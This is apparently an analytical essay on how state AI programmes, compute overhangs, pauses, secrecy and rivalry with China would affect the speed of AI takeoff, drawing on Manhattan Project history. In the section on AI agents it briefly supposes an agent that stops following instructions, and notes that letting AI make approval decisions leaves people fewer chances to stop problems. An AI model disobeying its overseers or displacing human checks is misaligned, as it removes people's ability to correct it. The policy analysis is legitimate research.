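Davidson also found that a takeoff two years shorter goes with AGI arriving three years later. He kept the difficulty of AGI fixed and varied the gap between partial and full automation. A wider gap gives weaker AI more time to help with research, which brings AGI forward. He did not vary the timing of investment, so this result does not show the effect of investing late.

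Some of the model's inputs now look dated. Davidson assumed that software efficiency doubles every two and a half years, whereas Cunningham and colleagues assume it triples every year. The model's median date for full automation, 2043, looks late for the same reason. The estimate of returns to research spending has held up better. Davidson estimated that software efficiency doubles 1.25 times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, and his 2025 work with Houlden centred on about 1.2.

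Investors also seem to have woken up early. Automating 6% of cognitive tasks would be worth about $3 trillion a year. AI companies' revenue is still far below that, yet their capital spending is approaching $1 trillion. The comparison is rough, because AI might be able to automate many tasks that people haven't yet given it. But if investors did wake up early, more of the scaling will be over before takeoff than Davidson assumed, which should make takeoff slower. Faster software progress has the opposite effect.

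### Two routes to the same compute

A simple example can separate the effect of timing from that of size. Suppose two governments each end up with ten times as many chips as their leading project has today. Software efficiency triples each year as long as humans do the research. AI matches human AI researchers when effective compute reaches 100 times today's level, and becomes superintelligent at 100,000 times.

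The early government adds its chips steadily over the next two years, so software has to improve only tenfold for takeoff to start, which takes 2.1 years. The late government adds no chips until takeoff starts. Software therefore has to improve 100-fold first, which takes 4.2 years, and then the number of chips increases tenfold at once.

From there, both projects have the same chips and need software 10,000 times as efficient as today's. The early project's software is 10 times as efficient as today's, so it has to improve 1,000-fold during takeoff. The late project's is 100 times as efficient and has to improve only 100-fold. If r is 1, software improves at the same constant rate in both projects, so the late takeoff lasts two-thirds as long. The table assumes that the early takeoff lasts a year. It also includes a project that never gets more chips, with λ (the effect of extra research)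 set to 0.5.

| Programme | Takeoff starts after | Takeoff lasts | Superintelligence arrives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, chips rise steadily | 2.1 years | 12 months | 3.1 years |
| Late, chips jump tenfold | 4.2 years | 8 months | 4.9 years |
| None, chips stay the same | 4.2 years | 38 months | 7.4 years |

The late takeoff lasts about 9 months if r is 0.8 and about 7 if it is 1.2, so the result doesn't depend much on whether the feedback loop sustains itself. It depends more on how quickly the project can use the new chips. These chips can run more AI researchers immediately, but a larger model has to be trained before anyone can use it. If a 100-day training run had to come first and nothing else improved meanwhile, the late takeoff would last about 11 months, and most of the difference would disappear.

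The early programme makes takeoff slower than the late one does. It still makes takeoff much faster than having no programme, because its chips are still there when AI takes over the research. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* similarly concludes that if AGI is near, more investment can greatly raise the maximum speed of takeoff, partly because developers can run more AI researchers when takeoff begins.

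The bottom row is unrealistic, however, because the world's stock of AI chips has been tripling each year. If the leading project's chips also tripled each year without the state, the project would have ten times as many after 2.1 years, and takeoff would start then anyway. An early state programme would change the date or length of takeoff only if it added chips beyond those that companies would have bought.

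The effect of an early programme also depends on what it buys. If it moves existing chips into the leading project, less remains for a later crash programme to add. If it pays for factories whose chips go to banks and social networks, a later government could take those chips too, and the early programme would have enlarged the overhang.

Some people see using up an overhang early as a safety measure. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an essay by Hadshar and Lintz, attributes the view in its title to OpenAI. Christiano similarly thinks that avoiding training AI from human feedback would slow progress now but lead to "faster and more abrupt change later", when people realised they had underestimated AI. The AI safety company Conjecture, in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, objects that nobody can clearly separate using up an overhang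 from discovering new capabilities, and that even a slight speed-up now could bring a catastrophe much closer.

In the example, the early programme lengthens takeoff by four months but starts it 25 months sooner. Accepting that trade for the sake of safety means valuing a month of takeoff more than six months of preparation beforehand. That could be reasonable, because researchers can study the dangerous systems themselves only once they exist. But 25 months is a lot of preparation to give up, and a government that wanted more time could get it more easily by not adding the chips.

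### What a late programme can add in time

A government that starts late can't build enough chips for a tenfold jump in compute during a short takeoff. Epoch AI has estimated how long each way of getting more compute takes, from the decision to invest to the first use.

| Way of getting more compute | Lead time |
|---|---|
| Renting chips | Almost none |
| Buying chips | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
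| Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | About 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

The factory estimate includes permits and other preparation. Construction alone takes two to three years, according to *Silicon ceiling*, which quotes the head of the chipmaker TSMC: "there are no shortcuts". Data centres are easier to speed up. xAI built Colossus, with more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, in 122 days. Epoch AI thinks a Manhattan-style project might also shorten lead times with political will and huge upfront spending. But even 122 days is longer than a three-month takeoff, and xAI could buy its chips from factories that already existed. In a four-year takeoff, data centres that a government ordered on the first day could speed up the second half.

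Long lead times make an early programme more valuable, because it can order things that a late one couldn't get in time. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the lead time. Private investors prefer to scale up in steps and check the returns before each one, so the growing delays slow the whole build-out. Epoch AI calculated that a trillion-dollar computing cluster, due around 2030 on the existing trend, would be delayed until around 2035. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. A state doesn't need commercial returns and could order everything at once.

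So far, however, private investors have been less cautious than this account predicts. OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 2.2-fold in the year to mid-2025. In 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion that year, three times as much as in 2025. Private investors already supply a good deal of the patient, large-scale funding that a state could offer.

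A late programme would therefore mostly reassign chips that already exist. Merging the five largest American developers would have given one project about 3.7 times OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. The project could also stop serving customers. Deloitte expected that answering users' requests would take about two-thirds of all AI compute in 2026. If that also holds for the leading developers, moving those chips to research would triple their research compute. Together, the two steps would give the project about 11 times OpenAI's research compute, close to the jump in the example.

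But a company could take the second step without the government. A developer whose AI had just matched its own researchers would have a strong reason to use more of its chips for research, and it might accept a few months of lost sales to get superintelligence. The state would then contribute the factor of 3.7 from the merger, and much of the rest would happen in a private takeoff anyway.

### How much overhang is left

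Over the past four years AI developers have used up one of the largest overhangs in the history of computing. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, huge amounts of text were already in digital form, and factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games. These factories could easily switch to making chips for AI. As a result, the world's AI computing capacity has grown about a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022.

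That switch can't happen again on the same scale, and a government that spent more on AI would face the same shortage of chips that companies do now. One analyst cited by Second Thoughts expects AI to use more than half of the world's memory-chip production in 2026 and 69% in 2027. Rents have risen even for four-year-old H100s, which suggests that few usable chips are idle. TSMC's most advanced factories are running at full capacity. According to *Silicon ceiling*, the five largest cloud companies have tripled their capital spending to more than $750 billion, while their hardware suppliers have raised theirs by only half.

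The remaining overhang is mostly chips being used for something other than frontier research. Shulman and Sandberg's argument implies that this overhang grows the longer AGI takes, because hardware improves while software lags behind. Hadshar and Lintz likewise thought it plausible that the overhang was smaller when they wrote than it would be later. In 2025 the trend for chips went the other way, because the leading developers' compute grew faster than the world's supply. If that continues, there will be more chips in the world for a crash programme to draw on in 2029 than in 2026, but fewer for each chip the leading developer already has.

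The trend will change once the leading developers have most of the world's chips. Epoch AI calculates that growing their compute fourfold a year would then require capital spending to more than double each year, even as chips get cheaper. That is possible only if AI greatly speeds up the economy. Otherwise the leaders' growth will slow before or during takeoff, and neither the companies nor a state will have a large reserve to draw on.

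Another kind of overhang appears only when a training run ends, because the chips that trained a model can then run many copies of it. Davidson calculated, using his high estimate of the compute that AGI would need, that the world could run about ten trillion AGIs by the time somebody trained the first. If training takes far less compute, there may be too few copies at first to speed up research much. An early programme can't use up this capacity, because the AI that would use it doesn't exist yet.

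### Rebuilding an overhang with a pause

The shortage of chips could become a surplus again if developers stopped training larger models while factories kept producing chips. Most of the demand would continue during such a pause, because people would keep using existing models. At the present rate, the world's stock of AI chips would grow ninefold in two years.

What happens next depends on how quickly developers can make up for lost time. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* examines this with two simplified models. In one, developers quickly catch up to where they would have been without the pause, so the ninefold increase arrives as a jump. In the other, they resume at the old rate from where they stopped, so there is no jump and everything happens two years later. The essay places the truth somewhere between the two but leaves open where. Catching up would probably take some time because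 developers need to test methods on progressively larger models, but experiments with smaller models during the pause could shorten that time.

The effect of a pause depends on which inputs it stops. Pausing only software research could be worse than not pausing at all, because chips would keep piling up. If the pause also covered chip production, much less hardware would build up. In the backfire model, pausing software improvements when AGI is near can greatly raise the maximum speed of the later takeoff. Sandberg saw in 2010 that slowing hardware growth might make a late breakthrough safer, but asked who would want to do that.

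A state project could create this problem for itself. If it paused for two years at the start of takeoff but kept building data centres, it would resume with several times as many chips, even without seizing any from companies. Its takeoff could then be about as fast as one after a late crash programme, though it would have had two more years to prepare.

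## One laboratory instead of several: secrecy, bureaucracy and lost competition

The calculations so far assume that a state project would use its chips and researchers as well as private companies do. It might use them better, because researchers at rival companies could share results they now keep secret. But wartime experience suggests several ways it could use them worse.

### What a merger could save

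Competing labs repeat each other's work. If one finds that a promising training method fails at large scale, the others may spend weeks of computing time learning the same thing. A merged project could run the experiment once and share the result. It could also combine the techniques each company now keeps secret. Some repetition is useful, since a second team may catch the first team's mistake, but five teams are rarely necessary. If the government closed four of the labs instead of merging them, it would gain their chips but lose much of this knowledge, which is in their staff's heads and files.

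Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) suggests that governments could also commission power plants, waive environmental restrictions and get round zoning rules for data centres. This would mainly help a programme that started early, because a data centre usually takes a year or more to build. It's also a weak argument for a merger, since a government could waive the same rules for five separate companies.

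In the earlier example of five equal labs, a merger raises effective research input 2.5-fold if each lab already uses a quarter of its rivals' research. The merged project would lose that whole advantage if it wasted 60% of its effort, or 40% if the labs already use half of each other's research. Those are large losses, but some scientists on the bomb programme thought secrecy was doing damage on that scale.

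### Szilard against Groves

The bomb programme relied on compartmentalisation, telling people only what they needed to know for their own jobs. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes how strictly the army applied this. Employees worked in small teams that could not discuss or inspect each other's work. Factory managers split their orders for raw materials among several suppliers so that nobody could guess the purpose. In June 1943 the heads of the Chicago and Los Alamos laboratories had to negotiate a written agreement with General Groves about what their scientists could tell each other. It named the people who could exchange information and ruled out any exchange about production reactors, weapons or timetables.

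Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had helped Einstein write his warning to Roosevelt, was the fiercest critic of compartmentalisation. He told Congress after the war that it had hidden the possibility of a uranium-235 bomb: "We could have had it eighteen months earlier." *Proposed Conversation with Bush* (1944), his notes for a meeting with Vannevar Bush, gives the details. Szilard and Enrico Fermi were measuring fission at Columbia University, while the chemist Harold Urey was working there on separating uranium-235. From autumn 1940, secrecy rules stopped the two groups from talking freely. Szilard and Fermi had made the relevant nuclear measurements but did not realise that separated uranium could make a small bomb. British physicists, who could discuss both subjects with each other, worked this out, and their government told the Americans in mid-1941.

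Szilard's example is convincing, but I doubt his figure of eighteen months, because only about ten months passed between the start of the restrictions and the British report. The Columbia groups had also missed the answer in the spring and summer of 1940, when they were still free to talk and Frisch and Peierls had already made their calculation in Birmingham. In his notes, Szilard also blamed a lack of money, which lasted until the end of 1941. All this happened before the army took over, so it shows the harm done by secrecy between research groups, which can occur with or without a single command.

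Others complained about the army's own rules. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after about a month, saying that the security policy meant doing an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back". James Franck, a physicist at Chicago, conceded in September 1945 that the officers had to be unrelenting about secrecy, but he considered the wasted talent and lost time a "stiff price" for the country.

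Groves believed that compartmentalisation made the project faster because it made people "stick to their knitting" and reminded them that they were there to produce a bomb, not to satisfy their curiosity. This is more plausible for factory work than for research. Goldberg (1995) points out in *Groves and the Scientists* that Groves saw the scientists' work as only one of many critical components. Most of the work was in factories, where someone could operate a separator well without knowing what the job was for, but a researcher looking for a better way to separate uranium needed to know. Such researchers make up a much larger share of the people developing AI, so the same rules would probably do more harm.

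Groves allowed an exception at Los Alamos, where the problems were hardest. Oppenheimer insisted on weekly scientific colloquia there, according to the Nuclear Museum, although the openness did not extend outside the laboratory. Los Alamos found a way to make implosion work within a year of abandoning the plutonium gun. Soviet spies also had their greatest success there, partly because it had the most valuable secrets. A state AI project would face the same choice between letting its researchers talk and limiting what any one of them could give away.

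A merged project that kept its teams in strict compartments could lose the main benefit of merging, because teams that can't read each other's results are in effect separate labs. Today's companies at least learn from each other's papers, products and former employees, whereas nobody on the Manhattan Project could even travel between sites without General Groves's permission.

### What happened to secret inventions

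The best measurement of how secrecy affects later invention comes from a different wartime programme. From July 1940 the US Patent Office could order inventors to keep their inventions secret. It eventually did so for about 11,200 applications, roughly one in 25, including some on radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. An order suspended the application and forbade the inventor to disclose the idea, on penalty of up to two years in prison. On 30 November 1945 the government lifted nearly all the orders.

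Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this mass release as a natural experiment. A secret application from 1940 might have stayed secret for five years and one from 1945 for only months, so he could compare long and short secrecy after allowing for differences between technical fields and filing years. He also compared 6,353 secret patents granted by 1979 with ordinary patents and with 13,131 that officials had reviewed for secrecy and left open. He measured later invention mainly by whether subsequent patents cited the earlier ones.

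Among firms without contracts from the government's wartime research office, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940. Patents that officials had reviewed but left open showed no such pattern, which suggests that the longer secrecy of the 1940 patents caused the difference. The gap was largest in citations from patents filed three or four years after the original, and then faded. Long secrecy seems to have prevented some early follow-on inventions without permanently stopping inventors from building on the ideas.

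Firms also changed what they worked on. Those with a larger share of their wartime applications under secrecy orders were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest for small firms and those without government research contracts. Some may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents, though Gross thinks the pattern points to real changes in research.

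Gross found no detectable effect on citations for the government's research contractors, who could get permission to share secret inventions with trusted partners. Labs inside a state AI project would have more in common with these contractors, so the study suggests that secrecy would hurt AI firms outside the project more than the project itself. But a takeoff would happen mostly inside the project, so harm to outsiders might hardly slow it. The study can't settle the dispute between Szilard and Groves, because it left out the bomb programme's patents, and citations over several decades are a poor measure of how quickly one laboratory solves a problem.

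### Who would work there?

Security clearances can exclude the people a project needs. Fermi built the first reactor while he was still a citizen of Italy, which was at war with the United States. Szilard and Edward Teller were refugees from Hungary. Project leaders were short of trained scientists, so they weighed the risk each person posed against what he could contribute. Groves later wrote that "speed of accomplishment was paramount".

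Oppenheimer's case shows how much depended on Groves's judgement. Oppenheimer's wife, brother and friends had communist connections, and in June 1943 an army investigator reported that he might still have links to the party. The next month Groves ordered that he be cleared "without delay", calling him absolutely essential. As a wartime commander, Groves had been able to bend rules that a peacetime official would have to follow. In 1954, at the hearing on whether Oppenheimer should keep his clearance, Groves said he would not clear him under the law then in force, because he read it as not allowing a person's usefulness to make up for a possible danger.

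Many researchers at American AI companies were born abroad, including in China. A project that demanded full clearances would lose some of them permanently and others for months while officials checked their backgrounds. Forethought also expects that some of the best American researchers would be reluctant to work for a government project, and that people from other countries might not want to help the United States dominate everyone else. Pay is another problem. In *The national security case for public AI*, Lockwood ridicules the idea that a government could hire "affordable" staff with the skills of people at OpenAI or Meta. The state could avoid this problem by leaving researchers on company payrolls, as it did with DuPont's engineers.

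Ryan Greenblatt's formula for labour and compute suggests that progress would slow by about 12% if a project lost a fifth of its research labour but kept all its chips. The slowdown would be larger if the best researchers left. It would still be much smaller than the gain from pooling chips, unless foreign staff left in very large numbers or took their knowledge to a competitor.

### Bureaucracy and the right to buy things

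Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that a centralised project would probably be more bureaucratic than several companies, and that having fewer projects could reduce innovation. Forethought describes the note as rough and doesn't try to measure either effect. The bomb programme offers evidence on both sides.

Groves had little bureaucracy above him. Anyone on the project who thought something would delay the bomb by even a day was supposed to telephone him directly. In an interview published by the Nuclear Museum, he recalled that he saw no reason to report the trouble with the gaseous diffusion barrier to his superior, who did not want to hear about it and left him to settle it. He added that nobody should have let him work with so little supervision. He had this freedom partly because most of Congress did not know what it was paying for. When the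 project needed $600 million for one year, officials briefed a few congressional leaders, who helped hide the money in the budget. An AI project that needed hundreds of billions of dollars could hardly avoid more questions.

Conditions were worse lower in the organization. According to Szilard, the Chicago laboratory could not buy its own materials in 1942 because officials in Washington had given that authority to someone else, and this "nearly wrecked" the work on the reactor. The laboratory got pure uranium oxide through its director Arthur Compton's friendship with the family that owned a chemical company. Szilard privately arranged the first experiments on a better way to make uranium metal, and a college professor then turned his laboratory into a factory that made two tonnes a day. Szilard also blames officials in Washington for four months lost on an unsuitable contractor and five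 months lost by moving an experimental reactor to Tennessee. These are one angry participant's estimates, and the delays may overlap.

Dividing responsibility also produced bad answers. DuPont would ask the Chicago scientists for a safe distance between reactors, and they would assume the worst and answer ten miles. Szilard thought they would have given a very different answer if someone had asked them to balance safety against time and materials. Instead, DuPont was building a site with 180 miles of roads and 160 miles of railway.

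### Fewer independent bets

Suppose five labs each choose a research direction independently, with a one-in-five chance of picking one that works. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. A single project that pursues only one direction has a 20% chance. It can reach 67% by pursuing five, but only if its five teams choose independently.

The bomb programme nearly failed this test with its reactors. In 1942 officials backed a helium-cooled design. That September the Chicago scientists were ordered to stop developing cooling systems that could not produce useful amounts of plutonium by spring 1944. Szilard reports that they disobeyed. The physicist Eugene Wigner kept working on a water-cooled design with the help of one engineer. When DuPont's engineers visited in November, they spent half an hour on the alternatives to helium and ranked water last of four. By February 1943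 they had discovered the problems with helium and adopted Wigner's design. The reactors they built from it made the plutonium for the Trinity test.

Szilard's judgement was not always so good. He doubted that either the water-cooled reactors or the gaseous diffusion plant had much more than an even chance of success, but both worked. His favourite alternative, a reactor cooled by liquid bismuth, never got far enough to show whether he was right. But his main request was modest. He wanted 10 to 20% of the scientists to be free to pursue ideas they considered essential, regardless of the directives.

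A public-private design could give them that freedom. Forethought notes that the government could be heavily involved through defence contracts or partnerships without creating a single project, and that teams might keep racing each other even within one. In the Manhattan Project, the magnetic, gaseous diffusion and plutonium programmes had different scientific leaders and industrial contractors, and each tried to produce bomb material first. But there was much less competition within each programme. When Urey's group had a cheaper way to make heavy water than the one DuPont had chosen, officials refused to let the group develop it with another company.

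Another model is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that funded several COVID-19 vaccine makers at once. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* argues for a similar partnership because a new Manhattan Project isn't politically feasible. Companies in such a partnership would keep their own teams and could still disagree about methods. But if they also kept their own chips, the project would miss out on most of the computing power that a merger could provide.

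Separate teams could try to get both advantages by sharing a pool of chips. A committee would then have to divide the chips, and Szilard described in his notes how that can go wrong. Urey, Compton and the physicist Ernest Lawrence each led a project and sat on the committee that compared the projects. Each found it awkward to push his own project and held back when judging a competitor's. Many scientists thought that the decisions therefore fell to James Conant, the president of Harvard, who worked on uranium only part-time. Giving each team a fixed share of chips would avoid some of this, but it would leave chips with teams that had run out of good ideas.

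### Customers and their complaints

Private labs also learn from selling their models, because customers' complaints show developers where a model fails on real work. A government that closed a project to customers could replace the lost revenue, but it would find it harder to replace the millions of people who try a model on problems its developers never thought of.

Forethought suggests a compromise in which the central project trains and tests the models, then shares versions nearly as good as its best with companies, which adapt and sell them. This would preserve some revenue and feedback, and keep the public better informed about what AI can do. It would also reduce the secrecy that many supporters want from a state project.

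Losing customer feedback would matter most in the years before takeoff. A project that stopped serving customers during those years might start takeoff later, because its models would have had less practice with the messy problems that people bring to them. During takeoff, a lab can see for itself whether its AI is getting better at AI research, and if takeoff lasts only a few months, customers' opinions would arrive too late to affect it much.

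### Real jumps and apparent ones

Even a slow takeoff can look fast if outsiders learn about its progress all at once. Suppose a lab's models improve by one unit a month. If the lab releases a model every three months, the public sees steps of three units. If a secret project makes the same progress but reveals nothing until two years have passed, the public sees a single step of 24 units.

The atomic bomb was thousands of times more powerful than earlier bombs, but secrecy made the jump seem even more sudden, because the public learned in one day about more than three years of work. The army kept the project secret partly so that it could use the bomb before the enemy could prepare for it. Three weeks passed between the first test and the bombing of Hiroshima.

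Gross found a purer case of an apparent jump. He tracked technical words that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. Before 1945, words from secret patents were no more common in books and other patents than words from open ones. In 1945 the use of words from secret patents jumped, and it stayed high for at least ten years. The inventions had arrived gradually during the war, but someone who read only published material would have seen them appear almost together.

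Secrecy alone therefore doesn't make a takeoff faster as defined here, but it can take away much of the time that a slow takeoff would give outsiders. A two-year takeoff that becomes public in its last month leaves them about as unprepared as a one-month takeoff, because legislators can't write rules for abilities they haven't heard of, and companies can't patch software against attacks they don't know are possible.

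Private companies already cause some of this. They have stronger models than the ones they sell, and Anthropic's redactions keep outsiders from checking METR's findings about its pace. Companies have reasons to release models eventually, since they need revenue and want to impress investors, whereas a state project could keep everything secret for years. But a company whose AI had begun to do its research might stop releasing its best models to keep them from competitors, so companies and a state project could differ least in their secrecy during takeoff, when the difference matters most.

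### If AI agents do the research

Most of these frictions come from employing people. AI agents don't need visas, salaries or a reason to move to a secure site. They can also read a project's whole record of experiments before starting a task, which no human researcher has time to do. If agents did nearly all the research, a state project would lose much less from departing staff and poor communication between teams.

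Some compartments might survive, because a cautious project would limit what each agent could read. An agent with access to everything could do a lot of damage if someone stole it or it stopped following instructions. Software can check permissions instantly, so the agents would waste little time asking for access, but they could still miss a connection, as the two groups at Columbia did.

As AI speeds up research, waiting for human decisions would take up a larger share of the time. Suppose a round of research takes ten days of work, followed by a manager's approval for the next round. Approval takes one day at a company and three at a state project, so a round takes 11 days at the company and 13 at the state project. If AI agents cut the ten days of work to one, a round takes two days at the company and four at the state project. The slower approval used to make the state project's rounds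 18% longer than the company's, and now makes them twice as long. Either organisation could let AI make these decisions too, but people would then have fewer chances to notice a problem and stop.

Lost competition could also matter more. Copies of one model share the same training and may favour the same ideas, so a hundred thousand agents might try only a few distinct approaches. Five companies with differently trained models would probably try more. A merged project could keep all five models and give each a share of the chips, but its managers would face constant pressure to move chips to whichever model was ahead.

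## How rival states would respond

A government that merges its AI companies ends the race between them, but it may start a more hostile race with other countries. A rival government could build its own project, steal from the first one, sabotage it or decide not to compete. Its choice would affect takeoff, because the first project's leaders have a reason to hurry if they fear a rival, but losing chips to an attack would slow them down.

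The main American motive for a project is fear that China will otherwise reach superintelligence first and use it to dominate everyone else. But American companies already lead with private funding, so the government could leave them alone or hold China back by restricting its access to chips. China has more to gain from a sudden leap because it is behind, but it has fewer means of making one.

### What China could race with

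China's main weakness is chips. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated the computing power of one of the country's largest AI data centres, which the chipmaker Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images of the cooling units to work out how much electricity the buildings could use, and combined this with estimates of Huawei's sales. They estimate that the site has the computing power of about 81,000 H100 chips (90% confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000), or 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. They expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

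A single site may not be representative, but Huawei's total sales also suggest that China is behind in computing power. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 of its 910C chips, each about 0.76 times as powerful as an H100. Together they have the computing power of about 690,000 H100s, or 40% of what OpenAI alone had three months earlier. China's total is higher because it also has older Huawei chips, other domestic chips and a stock of Nvidia chips. But the gap in new production is wider, since Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia.

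Buildings and electricity are less of a problem for China than chips are. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity for all uses in China and 56 in the United States. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China's vast construction of power plants could help it narrow the gap in AI. Abundant power lets a developer run large numbers of inefficient chips, but those chips still have to be made.

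More money would not remove the shortage quickly. Huawei needs high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data, and Chinese factories make little of it. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. By then, the low performance of each chip will increasingly limit Huawei's output more than memory does. Huawei plans to raise performance by stacking circuits vertically, but its first AI chip of this kind isn't due until 2030.

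Until recently, Chinese developers filled part of the gap with American technology. They used smuggled Nvidia chips, rented others in data centres abroad, and trained their models on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites reporting by The Information that all three routes are closing. Anthropic and OpenAI have policed distillation much harder since September. Under a US rule that took effect on 19 November, data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies need a licence for their advanced chips (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC*, 2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned customers. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI, which got most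 of its Nvidia computing power abroad, has scrapped a planned $150 million deal in Indonesia.

Parekh reports that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek estimated in October that the American lead would grow to nine months, from between three and six, if distillation stopped completely. Nine months is longer than some of the takeoffs in the earlier examples. The restrictions make it harder for China to match an American project, but they also give it stronger reasons to steal from that project and to build its own chip industry. Beijing has been blocking imports of Nvidia chips and pressing companies to buy domestic ones.

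### Does China have a central AGI programme?

There is no good public evidence that China is racing to build AGI or superintelligence. Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution, told Congress in April 2026 that AGI isn't the goal of Chinese policymakers. He said they want to use AI, and support everything from chips to applications for that purpose (Chan, 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) likewise finds that China is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence.

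The behaviour of Chinese companies supports this. They compete with each other, and several publish the weights of their best models, such as Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, for anyone to download. Publishing weights makes sense for companies that are behind and want users, and Chinese models led this year in usage on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. But a government that wanted a secret lead in AGI would be unlikely to let its best developers give their models away.

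China could also have a secret programme, but it is unlikely to be ahead. Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger had taken 11% of Huawei's 910C chips by August, and outsiders can't account for all the rest. Still, if every 910C sold by March had gone into one hidden project, that project would have had less than half of OpenAI's computing power.

The United States has misjudged a rival before. It started the Manhattan Project largely because it feared a German bomb, but German scientists turned out to have made little progress. Rendall and colleagues warn that talk of a race could make China feel it has to join one. In October, they also doubted that the American government was consistently racing, because it had repeatedly loosened its chip controls and allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. The November rule weakens that evidence.

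### Countries that cannot match it

If superintelligence could locate submarines or stop missiles, it would undermine Russia's nuclear deterrent as well as China's. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) predicts that both countries would see an American project as a threat to their existence. Russia has too few advanced chips to run a comparable project, so its realistic options are theft, sabotage and diplomacy.

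Allies might ask to join an American AI project, but the precedent is discouraging. Britain sent scientists to the Manhattan Project, but in 1946 Congress stopped the sharing of nuclear secrets. Britain then built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. To build its own AI in the same way, Britain would need far more chips than it has.

Countries in this position have more to gain from international rules, and several proposed them in November 2026. France, Canada and four other countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. According to The Next Web, it includes promises of outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but no deadlines or common limits on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed. Later that month, Al Jazeera reported, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global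 framework within a year for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham then called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks.

These proposals could make a secret project more embarrassing, but none gives anyone the power to stop one. For now, China's response matters most to an American project.

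### Would a larger American lead calm the race?

Forethought describes one way pooling American chips could slow takeoff. A country with a small lead has to hurry. If pooling brought AGI sooner and increased the American lead, the United States could use the extra time to stop and check its systems during takeoff, when safety work is especially valuable.

The American lead might not grow, because China might centralise too, and Forethought thinks it could do so faster and more efficiently. Everlyn and colleagues report that the largest cloud company in China leases about a fifth of the country's data-centre capacity. If its share of AI chips is similar, a full merger would create a project with five times as many chips as that company has, about the same gain as in the American example. If λ, the effect of extra research, is 0.5, both countries' software would then improve 2.2 times as fast.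 The United States would keep the same advantage in chips, but China could make nine months' worth of progress in about four months. Matching mergers could therefore make both takeoffs faster and the American lead shorter.

Bureaucracy and lost innovation might also keep the American project from speeding up as much as its chips would allow. China could try to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the best chips. Even if the American lead grew, a government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it politically hard to pause.

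Forethought tentatively guesses that centralising US AI development would intensify the race. That seems right, because the more hopeful outcome requires China to hold back while the US builds its lead, and the US to hold back afterwards.

### Stealing the model

China could also cut the lead by stealing the weights of the best American model. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a scale of five security levels, on which only the highest protects against the best-resourced state attackers. Experts generally put AI companies at level two or three, and a developer could not reach level four or five with a few months of quick fixes.

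A merged project would have fewer systems to guard and more government help, but it would also be a more valuable target. Forethought points out that attackers might start earlier, before the project's defences were ready. If the project grew larger than the companies it replaced, it could have more staff and buildings through which secrets could leak. A secret project would at least stop outsiders from distilling its best model, because they could not query it.

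The value of a stolen model depends on when it is stolen and how many chips the thief has. Suppose China stole the model on the first day of an American takeoff but had one twenty-fifth as many chips as the United States. If λ is 0.5, China's software would improve a fifth as fast, so a six-month takeoff in the United States would take two and a half years in China. If China stole the model in the last week instead, it would get almost all of the software progress at once, although it could run fewer copies.

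The project could respond by tightening its security or by hurrying, since waiting to use a lead that might disappear overnight is risky. Tighter security is the better response, but it takes time and is harder to order than hurrying.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

Supporters of racing often see the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, represent this view with the numbers below. Higher numbers are better, and only their order matters.

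| Prisoner's dilemma | China refrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States refrains | US 3, China 3 | US 0, China 4 |
| United States races | US 4, China 0 | US 2, China 2 |

If China refrains, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by refraining. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by refraining. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both refrained.

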